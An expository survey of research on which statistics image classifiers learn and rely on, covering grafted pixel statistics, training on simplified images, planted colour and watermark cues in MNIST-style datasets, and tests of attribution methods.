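The exclusive-or is a second-order problem, because both inputs have the same average in each class but their covariance is $0.25$ in one class and $-0.25$ in the other. If the label instead indicates whether an odd number of three pixels is bright, any two of the pixels are independent within each class, and each is bright half the time, so only the third-order statistics distinguish the classes.

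Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, used these orders to study what image classifiers respond to as they train. They expected low orders to matter first, and motivate this with a Taylor expansion of the network's loss around the average image. For a single pixel the expansion is

$$\mathbb E[L(X)]=L(\mu)+\tfrac12L''(\mu)\,\mathbb E[(X-\mu)^2]+\tfrac16L'''(\mu)\,\mathbb E[(X-\mu)^3]+\dots$$

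Each term multiplies a statistic of the images by a derivative of the loss. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, high powers of it are small, and the divisors 2, 6, 24 and so on shrink the later terms further. At the start of training, the loss should therefore depend mostly on low-order statistics. As training changes the derivatives, later terms can grow. This argument gives a reason to expect the pattern but doesn't prove it, because the number of statistics also grows quickly with the order.

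### Grafting one class's statistics onto another

Belrose and colleagues propose two criteria for a network that uses only statistics up to some order. It should classify images of class A as B when they are given the low-order statistics of class B, and it should do no worse when higher-order information is deleted.

For the first criterion, they needed ways to change an image's low-order statistics while altering the image as little as possible. Quantile normalisation changes one pixel at a time. To turn a T-shirt's pixel into a trouser pixel, one finds where its brightness ranks among T-shirts at that position and looks up the brightness with the same rank among trousers:

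$$x_j'=F_{B,j}^{-1}\big(F_{A,j}(x_j)\big)$$

Here $F_{A,j}(x_j)$ is the share of class A images in which pixel $j$ is no brighter than $x_j$. If a brightness of 180 is at the 70th percentile for that pixel in T-shirts, and the 70th percentile in trousers is 40, the new value is 40. Each pixel then has the same distribution of values as in images of trousers. But a pixel that was unusually bright for a T-shirt is now unusually bright for trousers, so pixels that varied together still mostly do. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a Pekinese dog altered to match the pixel distributions of goldfish images still obviously shows a dog, with a reddish tint to its fur.

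The formula assumes that few images have the same value at a given pixel. A border pixel in MNIST is black in nearly every image, and all those black values have the same rank, so matching the target distribution would require breaking the ties at random.

Gaussian optimal transport changes the means and covariances together. One writes each image as a list of numbers, calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each class, and applies

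$$T(x)=A(x-\mu_A)+\mu_B,\qquad A=\Sigma_A^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\Sigma_B\Sigma_A^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_A^{-1/2}.$$

The map $T$ subtracts the old class's average image, mixes the pixels with the matrix $A$, and adds the new class's average image. With one pixel, $A$ is the new class's standard deviation divided by the old class's. If two pixels have variance 1 in both classes, and their correlation is 0 in the old class and 0.6 in the new one, $A$ replaces each pixel's deviation from its average with 0.95 times that deviation plus 0.32 times the other pixel's. The edited images have exactly the new class's means and covariances, even if the originals didn't follow a bell curve. Of all the maps that achieve this, $T$ changes the images least, measured by the average squared difference. Ten classes require 90 maps, one for each ordered pair of classes.

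A T-shirt image edited in this way keeps some of the higher-order structure of a T-shirt. Its low-order and higher-order statistics therefore conflict, and the network's classification shows which has more influence.

### Deleting the higher orders

For the second criterion, Belrose and colleagues generated new images that match chosen statistics of a class and are otherwise as random as possible (in technical terms, they have maximum entropy). They compared four kinds:

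- images with every pixel drawn independently from its distribution in the class;
- samples from a Gaussian distribution with the class's means and covariances;
- images that also match the means and covariances but keep every pixel between black and white, which a Gaussian does not guarantee;
- images that match the third-order statistics as well, within the same limits.

No formula exists for the last two, so a program started with a batch of images and adjusted the pixels step by step until the batch had the right statistics and was as varied as possible.

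Matching means and covariances generates clearly recognisable digits for MNIST, but the images it generates for CIFAR-10 look nothing like their classes. The average of many images of a digit already resembles that digit, because people write it in roughly the same place and shape, whereas a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph.

### How the effects rise and fall during training

Belrose and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary images and tested them throughout training on edited and generated ones. They used two modern convolutional designs, ConvNeXt V2 and RegNet-Y, and Swin Transformer V2, which combines parts of an image through attention instead of convolution. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and a larger set of photographs they assembled from ImageNet. ConvNeXt and Swin trained for 65,536 steps, with 128 images per step.

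From about step 16 to step 4,096 of training on CIFAR-10, all the designs assigned images with grafted pixel distributions to the new class more often than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, with a peak around step 512. For images with grafted means and covariances, ConvNeXt reached over 40 per cent after about 1,000 steps, or fewer than three passes through the training images. This is a large effect, since a network that recognised the original object would score close to zero. The effect faded later in training, often to below 10 per cent. Network size made little difference.

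Deletion showed the same pattern. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on images with independent pixels than on images with the right covariances. On some datasets, some networks were briefly more accurate on images with independent pixels than on real test images. The majority vote among copied pixels suggests a reason. Early in training, a network may roughly add up evidence from single pixels, and that evidence is more reliable when the pixels' errors are independent.

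For digits and clothing, accuracy on the edited and generated images still fell after its peak, but much more modestly. Belrose and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the fact that means and covariances alone can produce realistic images for these datasets.

This means the tests have less power on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. If a generated 3 has convincing strokes, a network that relies on the shape of strokes will recognise it as easily as one that relies only on covariances. An 8 given the means and covariances of 3s may look like a 3, in which case its low-order and high-order statistics don't conflict. So good performance on these images doesn't show that a fully trained digit classifier ignores higher-order statistics.

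On SVHN, none of the networks ever did better than guessing on images that kept only first-order statistics. House numbers can be light on dark or dark on light, in many fonts and colours, so a single pixel's brightness is little help in identifying the digit. Networks evidently learn low-order statistics first only if those statistics are useful for classification.

### Training on simplified images and testing on real ones

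Images with independent pixels are speckled in a way that the real photographs used to train a network are not. A fixed network may fail on them because of the speckle rather than because it relied on the dependence that the draws removed. Similarly, Hahn's white blocks could disrupt a network regardless of what they covered.

The disturbance can be large. Suppose a filter subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, and both pixels have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of 0.9 within a class. In real images, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-0.9)=0.2\sigma^2$. When the pixels are drawn separately, it is $2\sigma^2$, ten times as large, so the filter detects edges all over a smooth sleeve.

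One answer is to reverse the design by training a network on simplified images and testing it on real ones. Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2017) apply this logic to tabular data in *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets*. They compare a classifier trained on the original data with one trained on a copy in which each group of features has been shuffled independently among rows of the same class. If the two are equally accurate on the same test data, the shuffled data kept as much structure as that kind of classifier needs to reach that accuracy.

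Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, applied the reverse design to CIFAR-10. They made several imitations of the training set and trained the same network on each, from the same starting weights. They then measured its accuracy on real photographs and noted how long it kept pace with a network trained on the real set. For ResNet18, a deep convolutional network, the results were:

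| Training images | What they reproduce | Steps for which accuracy on real images matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples for each class | Means and covariances | About 50 |
| Images from a generative network for each class | Means, covariances and some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | A closer approximation at all orders | About 2,000 |

Fifty steps used 6,400 images, about an eighth of one pass through the training set. Over those steps, nothing beyond the means and covariances seems to have affected accuracy. The pattern held for LeNet, a deeper convolutional network, a transformer, and a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet.

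The networks differed in how much they gained from higher-order statistics. In the long run, a small fully connected network did better on real photographs when trained on the Gaussian samples than on the generative network's images, although the latter had more realistic higher-order structure. LeNet did better when trained on the generative network's images. Refinetti and colleagues conclude that accurate means and covariances matter more to the simple network, which fits the idea that convolutional networks are better able to use higher-order statistics.

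In the reverse design, real images are now the unfamiliar ones, so low accuracy is harder to interpret. High accuracy is still convincing, because the network can only have learned the classes from the statistics in its training images.

Training on simplified images shows which statistics a network learned from, whereas altering the test images of a finished network shows which ones it relies on. The two can differ, as in the simplest case that Refinetti and colleagues analyse, where a single unit separates two classes of points using a weighted sum of its inputs. Training first turns the unit's weights towards the difference between the class means, then adjusts them for the covariances, and finally corrects them using fourth-order statistics. Higher-order statistics of the training data therefore shape the weights, even though the unit computes only a weighted sum and cannot detect a combination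 of inputs.

Networks that learn to remove noise from images also learn low-order statistics first, according to *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026). But *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks simply learn frequent patterns first. Patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, may tend to be easy to describe with low-order statistics. If frequency is the reason, a network might learn a common third-order pattern before a rare second-order one.

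### Following means and covariances through a digit classifier

Refinetti and colleagues worked with colour photographs, while Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) used MNIST digits in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*. They trained fully connected networks, with one to four layers of 100 units, on Gaussian samples with the mean and covariance of each digit class, then tested them on real digits. These networks were about 2.4 percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real digits, which were about 94 per cent accurate.

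Networks can learn to recognise more than nine digits in ten from means and covariances alone, but they make roughly 40 per cent more mistakes than networks trained on real digits. The gap could be wider for a convolutional network, because it can reach 99.5 per cent on real digits. Training the same networks on digits with independently drawn pixels would show how much of the 91 per cent comes from the covariances and how much from single pixels.

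Fischer and colleagues also worked out how a network processes these statistics. Instead of sending one image at a time through the network, they calculate what each layer does to the mean and covariance of a whole class. A layer first applies weights $W$ and constants $b$, which turn a mean $\mu$ into $W\mu+b$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^{\mathsf T}$. This step keeps the two apart. The nonlinear step mixes them. For the simple nonlinearity $\phi(z)=z+\tfrac12z^2$, the average output of a unit is

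$$\mathbb E[\phi(z)]=\mu_z+\tfrac12\mu_z^2+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(z),$$

so a difference in variance between classes becomes a difference in average output.

Their version of the exclusive-or illustrates this. In both classes, each input has an average of zero and a variance of 0.3, but the covariance between the inputs is 0.25 in the first class and $-0.25$ in the second. A unit that adds the two inputs has a variance of $0.3+0.3+0.5=1.1$ in the first class and 0.1 in the second. After the nonlinear step, its average output is 0.55 in the first class and 0.05 in the second. A single unit has converted a relation between the two inputs, which neither input reveals alone, into a difference in average output that the next layer can use directly.

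In principle, the nonlinear step also passes on third-order and higher statistics. Fischer and colleagues argue that these matter mainly in the first layer. Later units add up the outputs of many others, and a sum of many weakly related quantities roughly follows a bell curve, which its mean and variance describe completely. To check this, they chose a network's weights using only the calculated means and covariances, then tested it on real digits. It was 3.3 points less accurate than an ordinarily trained network. Replacing the digits with Gaussian samples accounted for 2.4 of those points, so ignoring the higher-order statistics inside the network accounted for only about 0.9.

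They also constructed a task in which the two classes have identical means and covariances but opposite third-order statistics. Ordinary training reached about 96 per cent accuracy. The calculation using only means and covariances performed at chance, and adding third-order statistics raised accuracy nearly to the level of ordinary training. Networks can therefore learn from third-order statistics when simpler statistics do not distinguish the classes.

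It is uncertain how far this applies to convolutional networks. By the paper's scaling rule, third-order statistics shrink with the square root of the number of inputs a unit adds up. They shrink by a factor of 28 for a unit that receives all 784 pixels, but by a factor of only 3 for a 3 by 3 filter. The nine pixels under a filter are also strongly related, which weakens the argument that their sum follows a bell curve. Higher-order statistics should therefore be better preserved in a convolutional network. Fischer and colleagues suggest that fully connected and convolutional networks extract different statistical information. Their fully connected networks were only about 35 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, where convolutional networks do far better.

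### Three-point correlations in handwritten digits

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that image classifiers succeed by finding correlations among three or more pixels. They ask separately whether such correlations can distinguish the classes and whether networks find them.

For the first question, Batterman and Woodward converted the MNIST digits to pure black and white. For a given shift, such as three pixels right and two down, they calculated how often two pixels separated by that shift are both white, averaged over all positions and all images of a digit. Repeating this for every shift gives a two-point plot for each digit. The three-point version also requires a third pixel, at a fixed offset of (4, 8) from the first, to be white. They found that the ten digits are easier to tell apart in the three-point plots than in the two-point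 plots, and concluded that higher-order correlations can distinguish the classes.

They reach this conclusion by looking at the plots, without measuring how accurately anyone could classify digits from them. The three-point probability also doesn't isolate third-order dependence. If every pixel were independently white 10 per cent of the time in one digit and 20 per cent in another, the three-point probabilities would be 0.001 and 0.008, a clear difference due only to the amount of ink. Isolating third-order dependence requires first subtracting each pixel's average, as in the definition above.

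Averaging over positions also matters because it discards where the ink is. Networks that Fischer and colleagues trained on the means and covariances of pixels at fixed positions recognised about 91 per cent of real digits. Batterman and Woodward write that one- and two-point correlations are not enough to determine a digit's class, but that may be true of their two-point plots because these average over positions.

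Even a perfect answer to the first question would describe only the data, because a network could fail to use a three-point correlation, just as the copy model doesn't use $X_2$. For the second question, Batterman and Woodward rely mainly on Refinetti and colleagues, whose experiments show what networks learn from. They also cite evidence that the weights of trained networks develop strong correlations resembling those in image datasets, but this resemblance doesn't identify which correlations affect the networks' answers.

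The images generated by Belrose and colleagues allow a more direct test. Two of their sets match a class's means and covariances and keep pixels within the normal range, but only one also matches the third-order statistics. If a fixed digit classifier is more accurate on the set that matches them, the difference must come from the third-order statistics or from errors in generating the images.

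## Planting a cue whose link to the label is known

Nobody knows in advance which features of a natural image a network relies on, so it is hard to check whether a test of reliance gives the right answer. One solution is to plant a cue, such as a colour or a grey square, and choose how strongly it depends on the label in the training images. At test time, the experimenter keeps the digit or garment the same but randomises the cue or replaces it with one associated with the wrong class, so any change in accuracy must come from the cue.

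Giving the cue random values applies the permutation test of reliance to a feature that the experimenter controls. The experimenter can also decide whether the test creates unfamiliar inputs. It creates none if every combination of cue and object already occurs in training.

### Working out what a network reads from its accuracy

Suppose there are two classes, and the cue points to the correct one in a share $q$ of the images. A network follows the cue on a random share $c$ of the images and its own reading of the object on the rest. If that reading is correct with probability $d$, the network's accuracy is

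$$A(q)=cq+(1-c)\,d .$$

The table uses $d=0.75$ and a cue that is correct in 85 per cent of the training images, as in the first experiment below.

| What the network follows | Cue as in training ($q=0.85$) | Random cue ($q=0.5$) | Reversed cue ($q=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cue ($c=1$) | 85% | 50% | 10% |
| Each half the time ($c=0.5$) | 80% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Only the object ($c=0$) | 75% | 75% | 75% |

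The network that ignores the object is the most accurate one as long as the cue behaves as it did in training. Measuring accuracy at two values of $q$ gives $c$ even if $d$ is unknown:

$$c=\frac{A(q_1)-A(q_2)}{q_1-q_2}.$$

Measures of dependence don't show whether a cue's link to the label has reversed. A cue that is correct 85 per cent of the time carries about 0.39 bits of information about the label, while one that is correct only 10 per cent of the time carries about 0.53 bits, because anyone who knows that it is usually wrong can predict the opposite label. A network can therefore fail on test images in which the cue and the label are more strongly dependent than they were in training.

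### Coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on training networks to ignore unstable cues, introduced a coloured version of MNIST. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but the experimenters flip a random quarter of the labels, so a network that recognises every digit can predict only 75 per cent of them from shape alone. Each digit is red or green, and its colour matches the final label in 80 per cent of one training set, 90 per cent of another and 10 per cent of the test set.

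| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

If we take the grey network's test accuracy as $d$, the ordinary network's test accuracy of 17.1 per cent corresponds to following the colour on about 89 per cent of the test images. Its training accuracy can't be used in the formula because it is above 85 per cent, the most that the colour and the digit together allow, so the network must have memorised some of the training images.

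Following the colour was reasonable, because when colour and digit disagree in the training data, the colour is right about 65 per cent of the time. Invariant risk minimisation penalises a network for using features whose relation to the label differs between the two training sets, as the colour's does. If memorisation played little part, the gap between the two accuracies of the network trained this way gives a $c$ of about 5 per cent.

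The networks were fully connected, so these numbers don't show what a convolutional network would do. They also depend on how the colours relate to the labels. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used two colours for each label and found that invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training, although a network that saw only grey digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) made the colour the stable feature and the digit the unstable one. This is the same problem in the abstract, but the weaknesses of invariant risk minimisation were easier to see in this version, so it matters how a network processes colour and shape. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) uses a coloured Fashion-MNIST alongside the digits.

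Decoy-MNIST, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a grey 4-by-4-pixel square instead of a colour. The square is in a randomly chosen corner, and its shade identifies the digit in training but is random at test. Friedrich and colleagues used a Fashion-MNIST version in 2023. A network that uses only the square classifies about 10 per cent of the test images correctly, because a random shade matches the digit one time in ten. A network that uses the square for half the images and the digit's shape for the other half gets about 54.5 per cent right, if it recognises 99 per cent of digits by shape.

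Scores for single pixels can also understate a cue like the square. The square's shade identifies the digit completely, giving 3.3 bits of information. But any one corner pixel belongs to the square in only a quarter of the images, so if the corners are otherwise black, that pixel gives only about 0.83 bits. Shuffling that pixel alone may also have little effect, because the other 15 pixels of the square still show the shade.

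### Failing on a colour that carried no information

A change of colour can also ruin accuracy when colour is unrelated to the label. Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023), in *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features*, made three versions of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST. In the first, every image is green. In the second, each image is red, green or blue at random. In the third, each image has three horizontal bands, one in each colour, in random order. Every class has the same mix of colours. They trained a convolutional network on each version and tested it on all three.

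| Training images | Test: green | Test: one random colour | Test: three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, green | 99% | 40% | 21% |
| Digits, one random colour | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Digits, three bands | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Clothing, green | 91% | 49% | 25% |
| Clothing, one random colour | 91% | 90% | 85% |
| Clothing, three bands | 91% | 90% | 91% |

A third of the images in the second test set are green. If the network trained on green digits got 99 per cent of those right, it must have recognised only about 10 per cent of the red and blue ones, no better than guessing. The same calculation gives about 28 per cent for red and blue clothing.

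The first layer of the network suggests why. A filter has separate weights for the red, green and blue channels. Training changes a red weight in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial K^{\text{red}}_{u,v}}=\sum_{i,j}\delta_{i,j}\,I^{\text{red}}_{i+u,\,j+v},$$

where $\delta_{i,j}$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the filter's output at position $(i,j)$. In a purely green image the red channel is zero everywhere, so this sum is zero too. The red and blue weights never learn anything from the digits and remain random. A red digit then reaches the rest of the network only through these random weights.

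Elavarthi and colleagues conclude that networks trained on one colour rely strongly on it. This is true in that changing the colour changes the networks' answers. But the colour was the same in every training image, so it carried 0 bits about the class and the networks could not learn it as evidence for any digit. A fall in accuracy after a change of colour therefore doesn't show that a network learned a shortcut. The experimenter also has to train a network on images with random colours and check that it stays accurate when the colour changes, as the networks trained this way did here.

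The network's design made some difference. Elavarthi and colleagues had used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over a batch of images. Replacing it with layer normalisation, which rescales each image's values separately, raised accuracy on the three bands from 21 to 47 per cent for digits and from 25 to 62 per cent for clothing. Three standard convolutional designs trained on green images scored between 23 and 43 per cent on the bands.

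The failures were also hard to recognise from the network's confidence. When the network trained on green digits was wrong, it assigned its answer an average probability of about 0.85 on green digits and 0.94 on digits of random colours.

### Digits whose colour always matches their size

In the coloured MNIST task, the colour predicted the label better than the digit did. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) made the two equally predictive, so ordinary images can't show which one a network uses.

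Each image contains three MNIST digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits from 5 to 9 count as large, and the others as small. A small pointer selects the left digit, and a large pointer selects the right digit. The label is 1 if the selected digit is large. For example, if the pointer is 7 and the right digit is 9, the label is 1 whatever the left digit is.

Like an input of the exclusive-or, the pointer is needed to solve the task reliably but does not predict the label on its own. About half of all digits are large, so knowing only the pointer leaves the two labels about equally likely. Knowing only that the left digit is large raises the probability of label 1 to about 75 per cent.

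Each digit also has a hue between 0 (green) and 1 (red). In the ordinary images, large digits have hues from 0.75 to 1 and small digits have hues from 0 to 0.25. Hue and size are therefore copies for this task, like $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the copy example. A network could use either one for each of the three digits.

Khanzadeh and colleagues studied 18 networks. In each, a small convolutional network turns each digit into one number $Z$ between $-1$ and $1$. A switch selects the right digit's number if the pointer's number is positive, and the left digit's number otherwise. The output is the probability

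$$\hat p=\sigma(\gamma Z_{\text{selected}}+\beta),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Nine of the networks learned from images in which a digit's hue matched its size with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.5, and was otherwise random. Six more learned to respond to known mixtures of shape and hue, with the target

$$Z=\tanh\big(3\,[\cos\phi\,(2D-1)+\sin\phi\,(2h-1)]\big),$$

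where $D$ is 1 for a large digit and 0 for a small one, $h$ is the hue, and the angle $\phi$ sets the mixture. At 0 degrees the number depends only on shape, and at 90 degrees only on hue. At 45 degrees, a large digit in pure green gives exactly 0, because shape and hue cancel. The last three networks had a hidden connection, described below.

On ordinary images, every network was at least 98.6 per cent accurate. The three trained on images whose hue always matched the label used hue and scored 100.0 per cent, so choosing the most accurate network would favour those that do not use shape.

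To tell the networks apart, Khanzadeh and colleagues edited the images by recolouring digits or swapping them for digits of the other size. They measured the size of a recolouring by the change in hue and counted each swap as 1. Moving a digit's hue past the middle of the scale can change the classification made by a network that uses hue, but should not change that made by a network that uses shape. For the three networks that used hue, predictions that assumed they used shape were off by more than 0.05 in output probability for 32 per cent of the edits of size 1 or less.

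### How many mismatched digits it takes

These networks are unusual in having a separate pathway for each digit. Khanzadeh and colleagues also trained plain convolutional networks on the same task. The table shows how often these networks gave a different answer from the shape rule after an edit to one digit.

| Training images | Hue always matches size | 1% of digits have a random hue | 10% of digits have a random hue |
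|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.4% | 27.8% | 28.3% |
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

A network that followed the hue rule perfectly would disagree with the shape rule on 26.6 per cent of these edits. The networks in the first column come very close to this figure however many images they are trained on, although with 300 or more they make almost no mistakes on ordinary test images. Khanzadeh and colleagues conclude that they learned the hue rule. The shape rule fitted the data equally well, so training must favour hue, perhaps because a filter can detect a colour more easily than a shape.

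A few mismatches weakened this preference. Only about 5 per cent of digits in the last column have a misleading colour, because only half of the random hues fall on the wrong side of the middle. With 60,000 images, that was enough for the networks to follow shape almost everywhere.

In a simpler version with only pure red and pure green ink, one can work out by hand how often the two rules disagree. Each of the three digits can be recoloured or swapped, giving six possible single-digit edits. Recolouring the selected digit changes only the hue rule's answer, and swapping it while keeping its colour changes only the shape rule's, so the rules disagree after either edit. Editing the pointer makes them disagree only when the left and right digits differ in size, which is half the time. Editing the unselected digit never makes them disagree. The expected number of disagreements is therefore $2+1+0=3$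 out of 6, or 50 per cent. The plain networks trained on perfectly matching colours also disagreed with the shape rule on 50 per cent of edits.

This also limits any method that only observes ordinary images. The data are the same for a shape reader and a hue reader, so the method produces the same result for both. Its error rates for the two networks add up to at least 50 per cent, so its error rate for one of them is at least 25 per cent of the edits.

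### Choosing edits and checking the candidates

Testing every edit would answer the question directly, but there can be hundreds for a single image. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a way to need fewer:

1. Record a network's internal numbers and outputs on 3,000 ordinary images.
2. List every description of how the network might use shape and hue that fits these records.
3. Find the cheapest edit for which two remaining descriptions predict clearly different outputs.
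4. Run the network on the edited image and discard the descriptions that its output contradicts.
5. Repeat until no edit within a chosen cost separates the remaining descriptions.

If the true description was on the list, every remaining description now predicts the network's output to within 0.05 for all edits within that cost, including those nobody ran. With a cost limit of 0.5, which allows recolouring but not swaps, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, out of about 212 possible. Their total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for edits chosen at random. Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the results by running all the allowed edits, and found no errors in 1,728 runs where the true description was on the list.

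The list does not include the hidden connection that three of the networks have. These networks calculate a number for the pointer, but the switch does not use it and instead receives the pointer through a separate pathway. When the method could also set the pointer's number directly, with a cost limit of 1, 97 per cent of its conclusions were wrong about at least one allowed edit. Every description on the list assumed that the pointer's number mattered, so the method never chose an edit to test that assumption. Twenty extra edits chosen at random exposed 69 per cent of the wrong conclusions.

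The version with pure red and green ink contains an even clearer example of an unused internal signal. The signal matches the pointer's size for 99.0 per cent of digits whose colour and size don't match, but flipping it has no effect, and the network's answer depends on the pointer's colour. Information inside a network can go unused, just as a pixel can, so finding information about shape there doesn't show that the network uses shape.

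The guarantee applies most directly to networks like these, which summarise each digit in one number. An ordinary convolutional network spreads information over many units, and Khanzadeh and colleagues say that one would first have to learn how those units correspond to shape and hue. The edits don't require this knowledge, and they also worked on the ordinary networks.

### Whether attribution methods find the planted cue

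Many people would use an attribution map instead of editing images, and a map that marks the colour or the square would seem to show that the network relies on it. An experimenter who plants the cues can check this inference, because they know which parts of the image carry information.

BlockMNIST, introduced by Shah and colleagues in 2021, tests gradients in this way. Each image has two blocks, a digit and an uninformative pattern, stacked in random order. In normally trained networks, the gradients often highlighted the uninformative block as well as the digit.

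A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network applies the same weights $w_j$ to both blocks and adds the results:

$$s=\sum_j w_j\,(x_j^{\text{top}}+x_j^{\text{bottom}}).$$

The gradient with respect to pixel $j$ is $w_j$ in both blocks, wherever the digit is. This correctly describes what the model relies on, since drawing part of a digit in the uninformative block would change the output. It is wrong only as a map of where the evidence in this image lies. A convolutional network can easily behave like this model because it shares its filters across positions.

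*Feature salience* tested five attribution methods on photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. It compared convolutional networks trained on three versions of the photographs. In the class-linked version, 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats have a translucent watermark. In the class-independent version, half of each class has one, and in the third version none do. The table shows how well the networks separated the classes, measured by the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat.

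| Training photographs | Test: class-linked | Test: class-independent | Test: no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked watermarks | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Class-independent watermarks | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The first network relied on the watermark, since it lost more than 13 points when the watermark no longer depended on the class. The second network's performance hardly changed.

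An attribution method that detects this kind of reliance should give the watermark a much higher score in the first network than in the second. *Feature salience* is the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels divided by the average absolute score of all pixels. The next table gives its values for watermarked test photographs, averaged over cats and dogs.

| Method | Trained with class-linked watermarks | Trained with class-independent watermarks | Trained without watermarks |
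|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, $\epsilon$ version | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, $\alpha\beta$ version | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three networks. In a comparison of two of these networks, whether the watermark had depended on the class in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in the scores, while its presence in the test photograph explained 61 to 70 per cent. The scores were slightly higher for the network that used the watermark, but a score of 1.8 could come from either, so someone with only one network could not tell from that score whether it used the watermark.

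The last column is less of a problem for the methods than it seems, because watermarks lowered the performance of the network trained without them from 89.8 to 84.7 per cent. A map that highlights them may therefore reflect real reliance. The fairest comparison is between the first two networks, but even there the second network's outputs could have changed while its performance stayed stable. It may have used the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting the watermark's effect from the image of the animal underneath. Comparing each network's output on the same photograph with and without the watermark would measure reliance directly.

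### An edge filter gives similar maps

To see how much of a map comes from the photograph alone, *Feature salience* also applied a Laplace filter, which uses no trained network. It subtracts four times a pixel's brightness from the sum of its four neighbours:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-4&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter's output is zero in a uniform area and large at a sharp edge. It gave the watermark about 1.7 times the average score, much like the attribution methods. Even raw brightness gave the watermark 1.4 times the average. A map that highlights a watermark is therefore weak evidence about the network, because an edge detector would highlight it too.

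The watermark made the photographs brighter as well as adding edges. To separate these effects, new networks were trained with the code for brightness reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The photographs contained the same information, and the networks performed almost equally well. But Gradient SHAP and the $\epsilon$ version of LRP now gave the watermark lower scores than the same area without a watermark, and integrated gradients did so for the first two networks. Deconvolution and the $\alpha\beta$ version of LRP still gave the watermark higher scores.

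A network with one weight shows why the code matters. Suppose its output is $wx$ and a bright pixel has the value $x=0.9$. In simple cases, several of these methods multiply the weight by the input, which gives the pixel a score of $0.9w$. With the reversed code, the same pixel has the value $x'=0.1$ and the same network is $w-wx'$, so the pixel's score is $-0.1w$, nine times smaller in size. The score changes because a different brightness counts as zero, but the network relies on the pixel as much as before, since brightening or darkening it changes the output by the same amount.

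A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of each whole image. When lightness no longer depended on the class, the score of a network trained on darker animals and lighter vehicles, on the same measure as before, fell from 96.8 to 64.3 per cent. For every method except deconvolution, the score for lightness mainly followed the test photograph's brightness, whichever images the network had been trained on.

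These results show that finding a planted cue on a map isn't enough to validate an attribution method. The method must also give the same cue a low score in a network that doesn't use it. The results come from one convolutional design and from colour photographs, with the methods at their default settings, so they don't show that every attribution method fails on digits.

### From planted cues to natural features

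A planted cue shows what a network trained on coloured digits can learn to rely on. The results apply to a network trained on ordinary digits only if natural features compete with each other in a similar way.

The experiments suggest that whether a network uses the cue depends on how reliable the cue is compared with the object. In the coloured MNIST task, the cue was more reliable, and the network mostly used it. In the pointer task with perfectly matching hues, the two were equally reliable, and the convolutional networks used the hue. When some hues were random, the shape was more reliable, and reliance on hue faded as the training set grew.

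Most natural pixels resemble this last case. The corner pixel in the bags and trousers example predicts the label much less well than the whole garment does, so a network trained on 60,000 images is unlikely to follow the corner when the rest of the image contradicts it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* similarly argues that ordinary training has a good chance of finding a classifier that is right in every environment, if one exists. Digits come close to meeting that condition, since networks can recognise more than 99 per cent of them. It is less clear that clothing does, because shirts and T-shirts look alike in small images, and a weak cue could decide the label in doubtful cases.

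Artificial cues are also easier to isolate than natural ones. An experimenter can recolour a 7 without changing its shape, but can't make a bag reach the corner without changing its size, position or outline. But planted cues tend to stand out. *Feature salience* warns that this makes attribution methods look better than they are, and recommends planting cues that blend in with the rest of the image. A method that misses a bright square will probably miss a faint fold in a sleeve too, but finding the square is weak evidence that it would find the fold.

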